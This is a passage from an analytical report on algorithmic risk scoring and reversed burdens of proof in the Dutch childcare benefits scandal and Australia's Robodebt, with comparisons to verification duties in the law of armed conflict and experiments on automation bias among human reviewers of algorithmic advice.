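Amnesty International calls this racial profiling, arguing that nationality is in practice part of ethnicity. The regulator found discrimination by nationality but too little evidence of racial discrimination, because it could not establish that the department meant to distinguish by race or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty took its account of the software from the regulator, so their disagreement is about the legal category.

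### What the reviewing official saw

The tax administration told the regulator that the official handling a case "does not know why the system selects a case". The official had the application and the department's records, and could check details without contacting the parent, or could phone the parent, write to ask for documents, or invite the parent to a counter. Meanwhile the draft decision was on hold, which could delay the new payment. If the official accepted the claim in whole or in part, the department paid the allowance along with any arrears.

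Compared with Robodebt, this was a real review, because a person read the file, could ask for evidence and had the authority to approve the application. One argument for hiding the reasons for a score is that an official who does not know that distance raised it has to read the whole application and cannot simply look for confirmation of one suspicion.

In practice, though, officials learned from the selection that an application was probably wrong. An official who then found nothing could not tell whether the alarm was false or they had missed the error. If the screen had shown that the nursery was 40 kilometres from the family's home, one phone call might have established that it was next to the mother's work. Without that clue, the official's safe course is to ask for every document, and the parent then has to disprove a suspicion that nobody has explained. Researchers have since run experiments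 on how much such signals influence Dutch civil servants.

Amnesty International describes the model as a black box, and officials could not see how it produced a score. But the department had a scorecard that listed the points for each indicator, so it would have been technically simple to show officials the three or four indicators that had contributed most to a score.

In 2020 the regulator also reasoned that the model fell outside the EU article on solely automated decisions, one of the stricter rules in data protection law, because a person reviewed each selected application. It therefore did not test the model against that article, although the reviewers did not know why an application had been selected. The state advocate later advised that the selection itself probably can count as such a decision, which would undermine the regulator's reasoning.

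Amnesty International also wrote that these officials could label a parent a fraudster, however small the error. In describing the review, the regulator mentions only delayed payments, requests for evidence and checks on correctness. The worst consequences for parents seem to have come from what the department did after somebody found an error.

### Fraud detection that had to pay for itself

Political pressure to find fraud grew from 2011 and increased sharply with the "Bulgarian fraud". In this scheme, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, applied for benefits in their names, gave them some cash and took them home. Parliament then passed a law to intensify checks, widen the scope for fines and prosecution, and strengthen debt collection. The National Ombudsman objected in 2013 that there was less benefit fraud than the government claimed.

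Amnesty International, relying on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, reports that the tax authorities had to prove their new fraud checks were efficient by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the operation. In this report's terms, that requirement was a processing quota set in euros.

The effect of a requirement like this depends on how much a department can reclaim per error. A hypothetical anti-fraud team that costs €2 million a year would need 4,000 successful cases to break even if it could reclaim only the part of an allowance that a parent should not have received, say €500 on average. Under the "all or nothing" approach, it would reclaim the whole year's allowance, say €8,000, and need only 250 cases. In either case, a check that finds the parent's claim correct brings in nothing, so the time spent on it counts as a loss.

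Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct. The incentive is clear, but it is harder to show that a particular official acted on it. As with Robodebt, the evidence is of a target for the whole operation, and neither Amnesty's account nor the regulator's findings on the model show that individual officials had to bring in a set amount.

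### The label of intent or gross negligence

Parents could not repay in instalments if the tax authorities decided that they had acted with intent or gross negligence. Judging properly whether somebody meant to cheat takes time. According to Amnesty International, again drawing on the 2020 inquiry, the authorities instead assumed intent or gross negligence by default, without any verification, when parents they already regarded as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. The €3,000 threshold was meant to speed up the handling of thousands of requests for payment arrangements.

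Neither amount is unusual. A family with several children in day care for 32 hours a week can easily exceed €10,000. The thresholds also worked against poorer parents, because the state reimburses up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3 per cent for high-income families.

If two parents each spent €8,000 a year on childcare, the poorer one would receive €7,680 at those rates and the richer one €2,664. If both forgot to sign the contract and the department reclaimed the whole year, only the poorer parent would owe more than the €3,000 threshold. That parent could then get the label and have to repay everything at once, despite having made the same mistake and being less able to pay.

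This was bulk approval, and it did not require artificial intelligence. An official who applied the threshold only compared one number with another, because the rule had removed the judgment the official was there to make. It is probably the clearest example of nominal sign-off among the practices that the Dutch inquiries examined.

A misunderstanding between offices had a similar effect. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) describes a checkbox called "1x1", which meant that somebody should look at a case further. The authorities ticked it by default, before any manual assessment, for certain people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and believed that a ticked box marked a verified fraud, so they treated these people as having no right to a personal payment plan. Each office may have done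 its job correctly as it understood it.

### One register, several sets of rules

The three researchers, from Delft University of Technology, used a method that engineers developed to find unsafe interactions in complex systems such as aircraft, where each part may be working as designed. They found two problems in the Dutch tax administration besides the misread box.

Several divisions could enter and change risk signals in one central database, and each followed its own standards. A caseworker who opened a signal could not reliably see who had registered it, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. A note based on a vague tip could look the same as one made after an investigation. Caseworkers could therefore have a lot of information without being able to judge how reliable it was.

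The other problem was a watch list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Any later signal about a listed person went through one of several risk models to a caseworker for a personal check. Closer scrutiny finds more errors, and each error found made a finding of fraud, justified or not, more likely. Until 2019 the administration also trained and tested the risk models on data from the list, so a model could learn what a suspicious person looks like from suspicions alone.

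Enbergs and colleagues collected no new evidence from officials or parents. Their facts about the register come mainly from an investigation published in 2021 by the accountancy firm PwC. They searched the case documents with a GPT-4 tool and checked its output themselves. Their account explains how errors could multiply, but not how often they did. It is still useful alongside the regulator's findings, because inspecting only the scoring model would have missed both the checkbox and the watch list.

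### Group investigations of childcare agencies

The anti-fraud team that pursued parents group by group was called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, or CAF. A "facilitator" was somebody who organised fraud through other people's applications, and the team often suspected childcare agencies. Its cases began with a tip, such as a municipal health service reporting that a childminder looked after too many children, or somebody noticing that several parents' accounts had been accessed from one internet address in quick succession.

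Staff then ran a database query on the parents connected with the tip. One request form that Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained listed about twenty items to look up for each person, including both nationalities, any sharp fall in income, whether post came back undelivered, and whether the address was in the Dutch Antilles. From 2014, staff summarised the results in a short document called a quick scan, which included a table of nationalities. They reasoned that a group from the same background might point to organised abuse. They met every two weeks to decide what to do next, relying mainly on their own experience and without fixed criteria.

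Two cases from early 2014 show how far officials took this reasoning. In the first, another part of the tax administration had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, filed from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam, and suspected that somebody was exploiting these people. In response, benefits staff pulled the records of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare allowance since the start of 2013. Their quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The administration said it took the matter no further, but the regulator could not verify this.

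The second case began when two citizen numbers from an old fraud file became active again. Staff queried all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare allowance in the preceding seven months, classed 246 as risky and decided to send them letters.

In both cases, officials rather than a model extended suspicion from a few people to a whole nationality. Amnesty International also reports that officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest" and selected such families by hand. The regulator found no evidence in the queries and quick scans that nationality helped to detect organised fraud. It also read the minutes of the fortnightly meetings from March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had decided the next step. No such minutes exist for the years in which most of the group cases arose.

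In early 2018, one employee questioned what nationality added to the quick scans, and in April reported that staff would leave it out. Managers did not stop requesting it in the underlying queries until June 2019. The change was small and late, but it is one of the few documented cases in either welfare scheme where an official's doubt changed a procedure.

### How much of the harm ran through the model

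There is a good argument that the algorithm gets too much blame in discussions of AI, which often present the Dutch scandal as the case in which an algorithm ruined thousands of families. Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, concedes part of this argument. It describes the model as a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not trace all the harm to it.

The group investigations are the strongest reason for doubt. The tax administration told the regulator that the model did not select the CAF cases, which began with tips. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report was the first official report to expose the affair. It covered 232 families, all caught in the investigation of one childcare agency.

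By a rough estimate, the model could account for at most about a sixth of the 43,000 recognised victims. The regulator's description implies that officials received 100 applications a month from the model, which makes 1,200 a year, or about 7,200 from 2013 to 2018. The estimate assumes that every application belonged to a different family and that all of those families suffered. It rests on a single statement about the selection and covers only this model, although the watch list fed others as well.

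A parent whom the model picked wrongly, and whose papers were in order, faced a delay and a demand for documents. That could be serious for a family that needed the money to pay the nursery, but it was temporary. The "all or nothing" rule made an error ruinous, and parents would have faced the same rule if a lottery had picked 100 applications a month.

These points do not prove that the model played no part in selecting group cases. That claim comes from the administration, which had already misinformed the regulator once, and an employee had deleted the results of the monthly nationality queries, citing privacy rules. The administration also admitted that CAF staff sometimes looked up the risk scores of parents in a suspected group to see whether many were high. Scores that partly reflected the parents' citizenship could therefore make a tip about an agency look stronger.

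A lottery would in principle have given Dutch and foreign parents the same chance of a check, whereas the model raised the chance for foreign parents. Because the penalty for a small error was so severe, even a modest difference in the chance of a check could lead to a large difference in harm. The model probably caused a minority of the harm, but it distributed that part unfairly. Better scores would have exposed fewer families, while recovering money in proportion to the error would have protected nearly everyone who made a minor one, however they were selected.

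### What the parliamentary inquiries blamed

The 2020 parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised the tax administration and ministers, parliament for passing a harsh law that left no room for individual circumstances, and the administrative judges for upholding the harsh reading of that law. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry, which examined fraud policy more broadly, likewise found that government, parliament and the courts had all failed people. It warned that this could happen again because the underlying patterns remained.

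In 2016 and 2017 four bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. An advisory committee later concluded that the department had deliberately sought the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them. The government's internal audit service confirmed that the model used nationality and that staff had requested nationality data in CAF cases.

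Blaming this many institutions is historically fair, but it can let each one shift responsibility to the others. The Dutch case also differs from Robodebt, whose central calculation had no proper legal basis. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court read Dutch law as requiring full repayment, which constrained any official who wanted to spare a parent. Showing that official the scorecard would have changed little. In the group stoppages, however, the department went further than the law allowed, so an official or manager could have objected on legal grounds.

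### Compensation, and a possible second failure of checking

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authorities had wrongly accused of fraud. A flat sum was attractive because many parents had already waited years and fully reconstructing each file would take years more. Amnesty International objected that the payment ignored individual circumstances and did not specifically compensate for discrimination. It also said that changing political demands and complicated procedures kept delaying the scheme.

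By 2026 about 69,000 people had applied. On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received recognition (summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). NRC relied on internal emails and memos and on seven people closely involved in assessing the applications. They said that senior officials and the responsible politicians had ignored repeated internal warnings, and that the errors had delayed help for real victims.

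If NRC is right, only a little over half of the 43,000 recognitions were correct, and the undeserved payments came to at least €600 million. The maximum share of victims whose harm could be attributed to the scoring model would also rise, from about a sixth to nearly a third, because there would be fewer real victims.

The finance ministry did not explicitly contradict the newspaper, but replied that no well-founded conclusion about the number was possible without reassessing every file. An exact number would require that, but a random sample of 400 files would give the error rate to within about five percentage points, provided assessors could still tell from the papers who had been harmed. The cabinet has no plan to find out how much it paid wrongly or to reclaim the money, and the parents concerned can still apply for further compensation.

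In some respects this looks like a second case of cursory checking of many cases. The state was again under strong pressure to finish tens of thousands of cases, and, according to NRC, superiors again passed over doubts raised by the people who did the checking. This time the pressure favoured approving claims and arose without a risk model.

The comparison has limits. The errors went in the parents' favour, and some may have been acceptable. Refusing a real victim would have repeated the original injustice, so a government could reasonably accept weak claims in order to miss fewer strong ones. Had it said so openly, it could have set a maximum for the errors it would tolerate and measured them against it. NRC's figure also comes from anonymous insiders, not an audit. Several of them may have worked from the same memos, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate counts would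 be.

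## Who had to prove what, in the benefit cases and in the law of armed conflict

Dutch parents whose compensation claims look doubtful now keep the money. During the scandal, doubt counted against them, as it did against Australians under Robodebt. A reversed burden of proof is a rule or practice under which the flagged person must disprove the flag, instead of the authority proving it. The burden of proof determines what a reviewer does when the available evidence cannot settle a case, and mass flagging produces many such cases.

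Benefits offices everywhere ask claimants for evidence such as payslips, and this does not in itself reverse the burden of proof. The problem arises when an office pays first and checks years later. Claimants who cannot prove their entitlement by then owe a debt for money they have already spent, which is worse than the hardship of being refused it at the start.

### From a discrepancy letter to a debt

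The fullest record of how Robodebt shifted the work of proof comes from the case of Deanna Amato, a local government worker who challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Both sides accepted the facts in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). A compliance officer handled her case under Employment Income Confirmation, the version of Robodebt that replaced the online phase in February 2017.

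The process began with a registered letter. It told recipients that the tax office's information differed from what they had reported, and that the department might apply the tax office's dates and income to their record. If the post office confirmed delivery and 28 days passed without a reply, an officer took over, with instructions to:

1. average the tax figure over the period of employment, and continue if this produced a debt of more than A$50;
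2. search the department's records for anything that explained the gap, such as an earlier debt for the same job;
3. choose the income figures for the calculation, which could be the tax data or previously verified income, but not what the person had reported at the time unless the officer could verify it in conversation with them;
4. make two genuine attempts to phone the person;
5. if the calls failed or explained nothing, treat the calculation as accurate enough to conclude that the person owed a debt;
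6. decide whether to add a penalty, which applied to people who had not supplied information.

The department did not ask the employer for information in any of these steps, although it had the legal power to demand it. If a recipient did not respond, the department left their own income reports out of the calculation and could apply the penalty. An officer whose calls went unanswered had only the averaged figure to use, unless the department's records explained the gap.

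Amato had not replied because she had moved house in 2014. She no longer received benefits, so she had no duty to report her new address, and the department kept writing to the old one even after one of its letters came back. On 27 February 2018, at 8.21 in the morning, an officer calculated a provisional debt, and minutes later left a phone message. A second call, at 10.49 the next day, went unanswered. At 11.42 the officer decided that Amato owed A$2,924.28, and the department added a penalty of A$291.10.

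The department was claiming back more than the A$2,882.20 it had paid her in the period concerned. The officer had counted a fortnight for which she had received nothing. The instructions required the officer to check her payment history, and the officer had marked the record as checked.

After that, the software could collect without further approval. The department referred debts of A$20 or more to the tax office for automatic matching if the person had left the benefit system and had no repayment arrangement. In September 2018 it took Amato's entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant four months later.

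When Amato phoned in February 2019, another officer checked the decision, found the extra fortnight and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42 before penalty. That officer had the file open, knew Amato disputed the debt and had authority to correct errors, but kept the averaging because it was not an error under the instructions.

Amato sued in June 2019. In July the department finally wrote to the café where she had worked and to her bank. The café replied within a week and the bank within two. The new calculation showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her in two others, so overall it had underpaid her by about A$485.

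Other recipients received the letters but no longer had the papers. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, describes people trying to obtain payslips and bank statements from several years before. The Royal Commission heard evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts without such documents, and that some people felt pressured to borrow or withdraw their retirement savings early to pay. Parliament had made this worse in 2016 by abolishing a six-year limit on recovering such debts. Such limits exist partly because people lose papers, and the Royal Commission recommended restoring this one.

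The department's position had some merit, because recipients have a duty to report their income and know their own work history better than an official does. If silence had no consequences, a dishonest claimant could escape by ignoring the department's letters. But the department could have asked silent claimants' employers, as its officers had done before 2015, and dishonesty was not a large enough problem to justify treating silence as suspicious. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Commissioner Holmes wrote that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule on the evidence before her.

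### Why the tribunal rulings changed nothing

Many of the people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister critical of the earlier Coalition governments cited the Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. He dated the first decision with full reasons to 8 March 2017, when tribunal member Terry Carney concluded that the scheme was unlawful. That was more than two and a half years before the government stopped using averaging.

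A tribunal decision settles one debt and does not bind the department in later cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". If the department thought the tribunal was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. It did not appeal, and so avoided the publicity.

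Some responsible officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling. Recipients would normally complain to her reviewers before going to the tribunal.

About 381,000 people later got refunds, roughly 900 for each of the 424 successful cases. The department applied the tribunal's reading of the law only to people who had appealed and won, so the reversed burden also applied to correcting the scheme's mistake. The lawyer Joel Townsend told LSJ that when government makes disadvantaged people disprove something, many of them will be unable to. The people least able to answer a letter were presumably also the least likely to appeal.

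Holmes recommended that the department bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney judges that people can again get individual errors corrected, but that the reforms do little to prevent errors built into a whole system. Carney has a personal stake because the department ignored his own rulings, but the numbers support his distinction.

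### What the Commonwealth conceded in Amato

On 25 November 2019, two weeks after Amato's lawyers filed their argument, the Commonwealth conceded the main points. According to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, it accepted that raising the debt by averaging, adding a 10 per cent penalty and seizing her tax refund were all unlawful. Justice Davies made orders two days later with both sides' consent. According to the orders, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the decision-maker had "no probative material" for assuming that Amato had earned the same amount every fortnight. The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", as quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

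Under the Social Security Act, an overpayment is a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, for instance because the person was not entitled to the money. In Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), Amato's lawyers had also argued that an officer must therefore have a rational basis for finding a debt before demanding payment, and that the scheme had reversed this burden without authority from parliament.

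Victoria Legal Aid does not list this argument among the points conceded, and the judge did not have to decide it because the case ended without a full hearing. Carney, like other lawyers, counts the reversed burden among the scheme's illegalities, but the Amato orders are not authority for that. The lack of a ruling hardly matters for Robodebt itself, since averaging proved nothing and a recipient's silence added no proof. It could matter for a scheme with better data. If a system's flags were right 80 per cent of the time, an agency could argue that it did have probative material and that asking people to rebut it was reasonable, and Amato does not clearly rule that out.

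### How a missing receipt cost a Dutch parent the whole year

In the Netherlands, the reversal of the burden of proof rested on the highest administrative court's reading of the law. Parents who received childcare allowance had to be able to show a written contract with a registered provider, the hours and price of the care, and proof, usually bank statements, that they had paid for it, including the share the allowance did not cover. Asking for these papers was reasonable, since the state was reimbursing a real expense. But the National Ombudsman found in 2017 that the benefits department had not made clear to parents which documents it still needed.

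Two Council of State interpretations of the law turned a small gap in this evidence into a large debt. The Council held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of care had no right to any allowance for that period, even for the part they had proved. It also held that when the department recalculated an allowance, it had to reclaim the whole difference and could not reduce the sum for hardship.

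Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, and the allowance covers 80 per cent, or €8,000. The parent pays the other €2,000. She can prove all of the payments except €200 that she paid in cash. Under the strict reading, her allowance is zero and she must repay €8,000. Under a proportional reading, her proven costs of €9,800 would entitle her to €7,840, and she would repay €160, one-fiftieth as much.

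*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) records repayments of tens of thousands of euros in many cases, as well as fines of up to 100 per cent of the amount the authority regarded as fraud.

The Council applied this reading for most of the 2010s, so a parent with a nearly complete file had little to gain from going to court. Each step in the reading had some support in the text and history of the legislation, and judges are wary of rewriting a strict law that parliament has recently passed.

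On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned both readings. It held that parents who had proved part of their costs were entitled to a proportional allowance, and that the department had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money and could reclaim less. The Council said it made the change because of the serious financial consequences it had seen for parents in many cases. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions in the meantime, so they had never required the harsher result. The Council concluded in a 2021 review of its own case law that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

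The change also gave Dutch officials a decision to make. Under the strict reading, an official who found €200 of the costs unproven had to set the entitlement to zero. From October 2019 the official had to work out how much the parent had proved and whether full recovery would be disproportionate. The officers in Amato's case were in the same position as Dutch officials before the change. They could make phone calls and search the records, but if they found nothing, their instructions fixed the outcome. When silence or a missing document counts against the flagged person, a reviewer can do a lot of work without having any decision to make.

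### The doubt rule and the duty to verify

The law of armed conflict starts from the opposite default. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Under Article 50(1), the doubt rule, an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider them one. Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so an attacker can be in doubt about what people are doing as well as who they are.

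Article 57 also requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. This duty covers both the staff who prepare an attack and the commander who approves it. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty is probably also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty, and that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

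Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage where a mistake can endanger a civilian: deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing how to recognise their members, classifying a particular person as a member, and finding that person. If it covered only the first stage, an armed force could carefully decide that a factory was a lawful target and then bomb a similar one next door without breaching the duty. NATO made this kind of mistake in 1999 when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, having taken it for another building.

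The duty is limited to what is "feasible", meaning what is practicable, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On Wolf's reading, a commander may weigh the civilians a precaution would save against its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, danger to the force's own troops or targets that get away. An army can cite these drawbacks, up to a point, to explain why an analyst had less time for each file, but not to excuse a deliberate attack on civilians.

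More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but several that matter most for AI-assisted targeting have not. Israel never signed it, the United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it, and India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties either. These states are bound by customary law, in which the duty to verify is better established than the doubt rule, especially in conflicts with armed groups.

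The United States long rejected the doubt rule as custom. In its 2015 Law of War Manual, the Defense Department denied that customary law required presuming anyone to be a civilian. The department revised the passage in July 2023, after years of criticism from legal scholars. The revised text requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This puts the burden on the attacker, but it does not go quite as far as the Protocol, because an attacker could have information indicating that a man is a fighter and still doubt that he is one.

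### How sure an attacker must be

Neither the Protocol nor the American manual sets a percentage. States do not read the doubt rule literally. A literal reading would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, which would rule out most attacks. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applied only when substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the available information, and did not override the commander's duty to protect troops. In 2003, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, on the information the attacker had, to believe that the target was a combatant.

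American forces have commonly required "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate. For drone strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration's 2013 policy required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt, though a later president could change that policy.

When a system scores people, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and so decide how much doubt the force will tolerate, before any analyst opens a file. Uniforms identify soldiers fairly reliably, but members of an armed group without uniforms have to be recognised by a combination of weak signs, such as changing phones often or belonging to a certain chat group, each of which many civilians share. In Wolf's illustration, people who show every sign are fighters 99 per cent of the time, but only half of all fighters show every sign. Lowering the cut-off to nine-tenths of the signs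 would catch more fighters and also more civilians. Wolf treats the choice of cut-off as one of the precautions the law covers, so the commander should estimate and weigh the errors at each setting.

### Who does the proving inside a headquarters

A person on a target list usually cannot respond, because nobody sends them a letter and they may not know the list exists. In the benefit cases, by contrast, the burden of proof was reversed by counting a recipient's silence against them. If a similar reversal happens in targeting, it happens between colleagues, when an analyst needs a reason to take a name off the list rather than a reason to keep it on.

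The burden of proof can matter more than the analyst's skill. Suppose a system proposes 100 names, and analysts have time to find decisive evidence on 20 of them. They confirm 14 and clear six, and the other 80 remain uncertain. The same work produces a list of 14 names if keeping a name requires evidence, and 94 if removing one does. The practice reported for the Israeli system Lavender, in which operators checked only that the person was male, would be an extreme form of requiring evidence for removal.

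Military lawyers can reply that the law has already chosen the first default. The attacker must verify the target, and doubt about a person's status counts in that person's favour. Armies build this into the vetting and legal review of each target file, which must contain positive evidence. A name proposed by software is only a lead for intelligence staff, and leaving a doubtful lead on a list harms nobody as long as no strike can follow without a full check. Israel responded to press reports in a similar way. According to Wolf, it is among those who argue that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which staff verify a proposed target just as they would without AI. Commanders can also be prosecuted for attacking civilians, whereas Robodebt compliance officers did not risk prison for averaging someone's income.

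This reply is right about the law, and it probably describes a well-run deliberate process accurately. But prosecution is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the crime generally requires intent, or at least recklessness, and a commander who honestly relied on a bad file has shown neither. The Australian case also shows that a correct legal default guarantees little. The Social Security Act already placed the burden on the department, but the instructions to officers reversed it. The Dutch parents, by contrast, needed the highest court to change its reading of the law. Targeting under the Protocol resembles the Australian case because the legal default is already correct, so the instructions to analysts matter more than the treaty text.

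The most important part of those instructions would be what evidence an analyst needs besides the system's score. Wolf doubts that a human operator could retrace how a system combined many weak signs, and suggests giving operators additional features they can judge for themselves. Compliance officers before 2015 had a similar rule, under which they could not claim a debt until someone other than the tax office had confirmed the income. An army keeps the burden of proof where the Protocol puts it if it requires equivalent confirmation and drops the name when the analyst cannot find any.

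## Experiments on people who review algorithmic advice

An analyst who must confirm a flag independently may still be swayed by it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). Some people instead show algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgement.

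Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches one's stereotypes. An official who does this may look independent because he often overrules the system, while still approving nearly every flag against a group he distrusts.

In military use, people have died from both too much and too little reliance on machines. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification systems failed and established practice favoured the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under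 extreme stress, rejected its output.

### Telling deference from justified trust

Following a machine is often the right choice. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that more human control is not always safer. She gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they could. She also warns that merely placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

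A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. Suppose a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer working alone is right 70 per cent. If the reviewer cannot tell which outputs are wrong, accepting them all is the best policy. Approval becomes automation bias when something in the file contradicts the output.

Experimenters can give some participants wrong advice, along with information that contradicts it, and count how many follow it. They can compare these participants with a group that gets no advice and a group that gets identical advice from a human expert. The expert group makes it possible to tell whether people defer to machines in particular. If people defer equally to machine and expert, this comparison shows no automation bias, even though nobody may be checking the advice. The source of the advice makes little difference to a family that loses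 its benefit because an official deferred to it.

These designs require a known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why automation bias is harder to establish in discrimination cases. The EU's AI Act expects human overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. But EU law has mostly defined discrimination by context and judicial intuition rather than statistics, so it is often unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

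### Citizens and civil servants in the Netherlands

The experiments closest to the welfare cases are three that the public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, they call for research that takes these biases seriously in government.

In the first experiment, 605 Dutch citizens assessed teachers with the help of a prediction of the teachers' performance, which contradicted other evidence the participants had. Participants who believed that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed that it came from a human expert, so the experiment found no automation bias.

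The second experiment, with 904 citizens, had the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is selective adherence, in which advice gives people a reason to act on a stereotype they already hold. It occurred to much the same extent whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

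The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Again there was no automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms.

That explanation is plausible, and the difference is unlikely to be due to a small sample, since the third experiment was the largest. But the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so they could not separate its effect from that of the job itself, including any training in equal treatment. Some participants may also have guessed the purpose of a question about an algorithm and a minority teacher. If the researchers are right, the experiment tested officials when they were most alert, and the effect may wear off. Repeating it in a country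 without such a scandal, or in the Netherlands years later, would help to test their explanation.

The participants also had specific evidence against the advice, whereas the Dutch benefits officials did not know why the model had selected a file.

### Professionals overseeing discriminatory recommendations

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow each system.

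The Commission's own summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, which sounds like under-reliance. EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it, and reported that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it.

An invented example shows how these findings are compatible. Suppose a man and a woman are equally qualified, and professionals without AI advice choose the man 55 per cent of the time. With an AI, they adopt its recommendation in one case out of five and otherwise decide as before. If the AI always recommends the man, he gets the job in 64 per cent of cases. If it recommends each candidate half of the time, he gets it in 54 per cent. The biased AI changes who is hired even though the professionals ignore it in four cases out of five, and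 because they ignore it so often, the fair AI leaves most of their own bias in place.

A high rate of refusals is therefore weak evidence of good review, because reviewers protect people only if they refuse wrong recommendations more often than right ones. This is especially hard with discrimination, since a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The bias appears in the pattern across many cases, which a reviewer who handles one file at a time does not see, so someone also has to examine the decisions in bulk.

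Reviewers can catch individual errors, however, when they have other information to go on. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff, who could compare the score with the caller's report, were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The study observed real decisions and was not a controlled experiment, so other differences between the cases may have played some part.

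Expertise alone does not always protect reviewers from wrong algorithmic advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

### Explanations, time pressure and accountability

Many proposals for better oversight would have the system explain its output, but this helps only if the explanation leads the reviewer to check something. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If Dutch benefits officials had seen which indicators raised a family's score, the list might only have made the score look well founded unless they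 then phoned the family.

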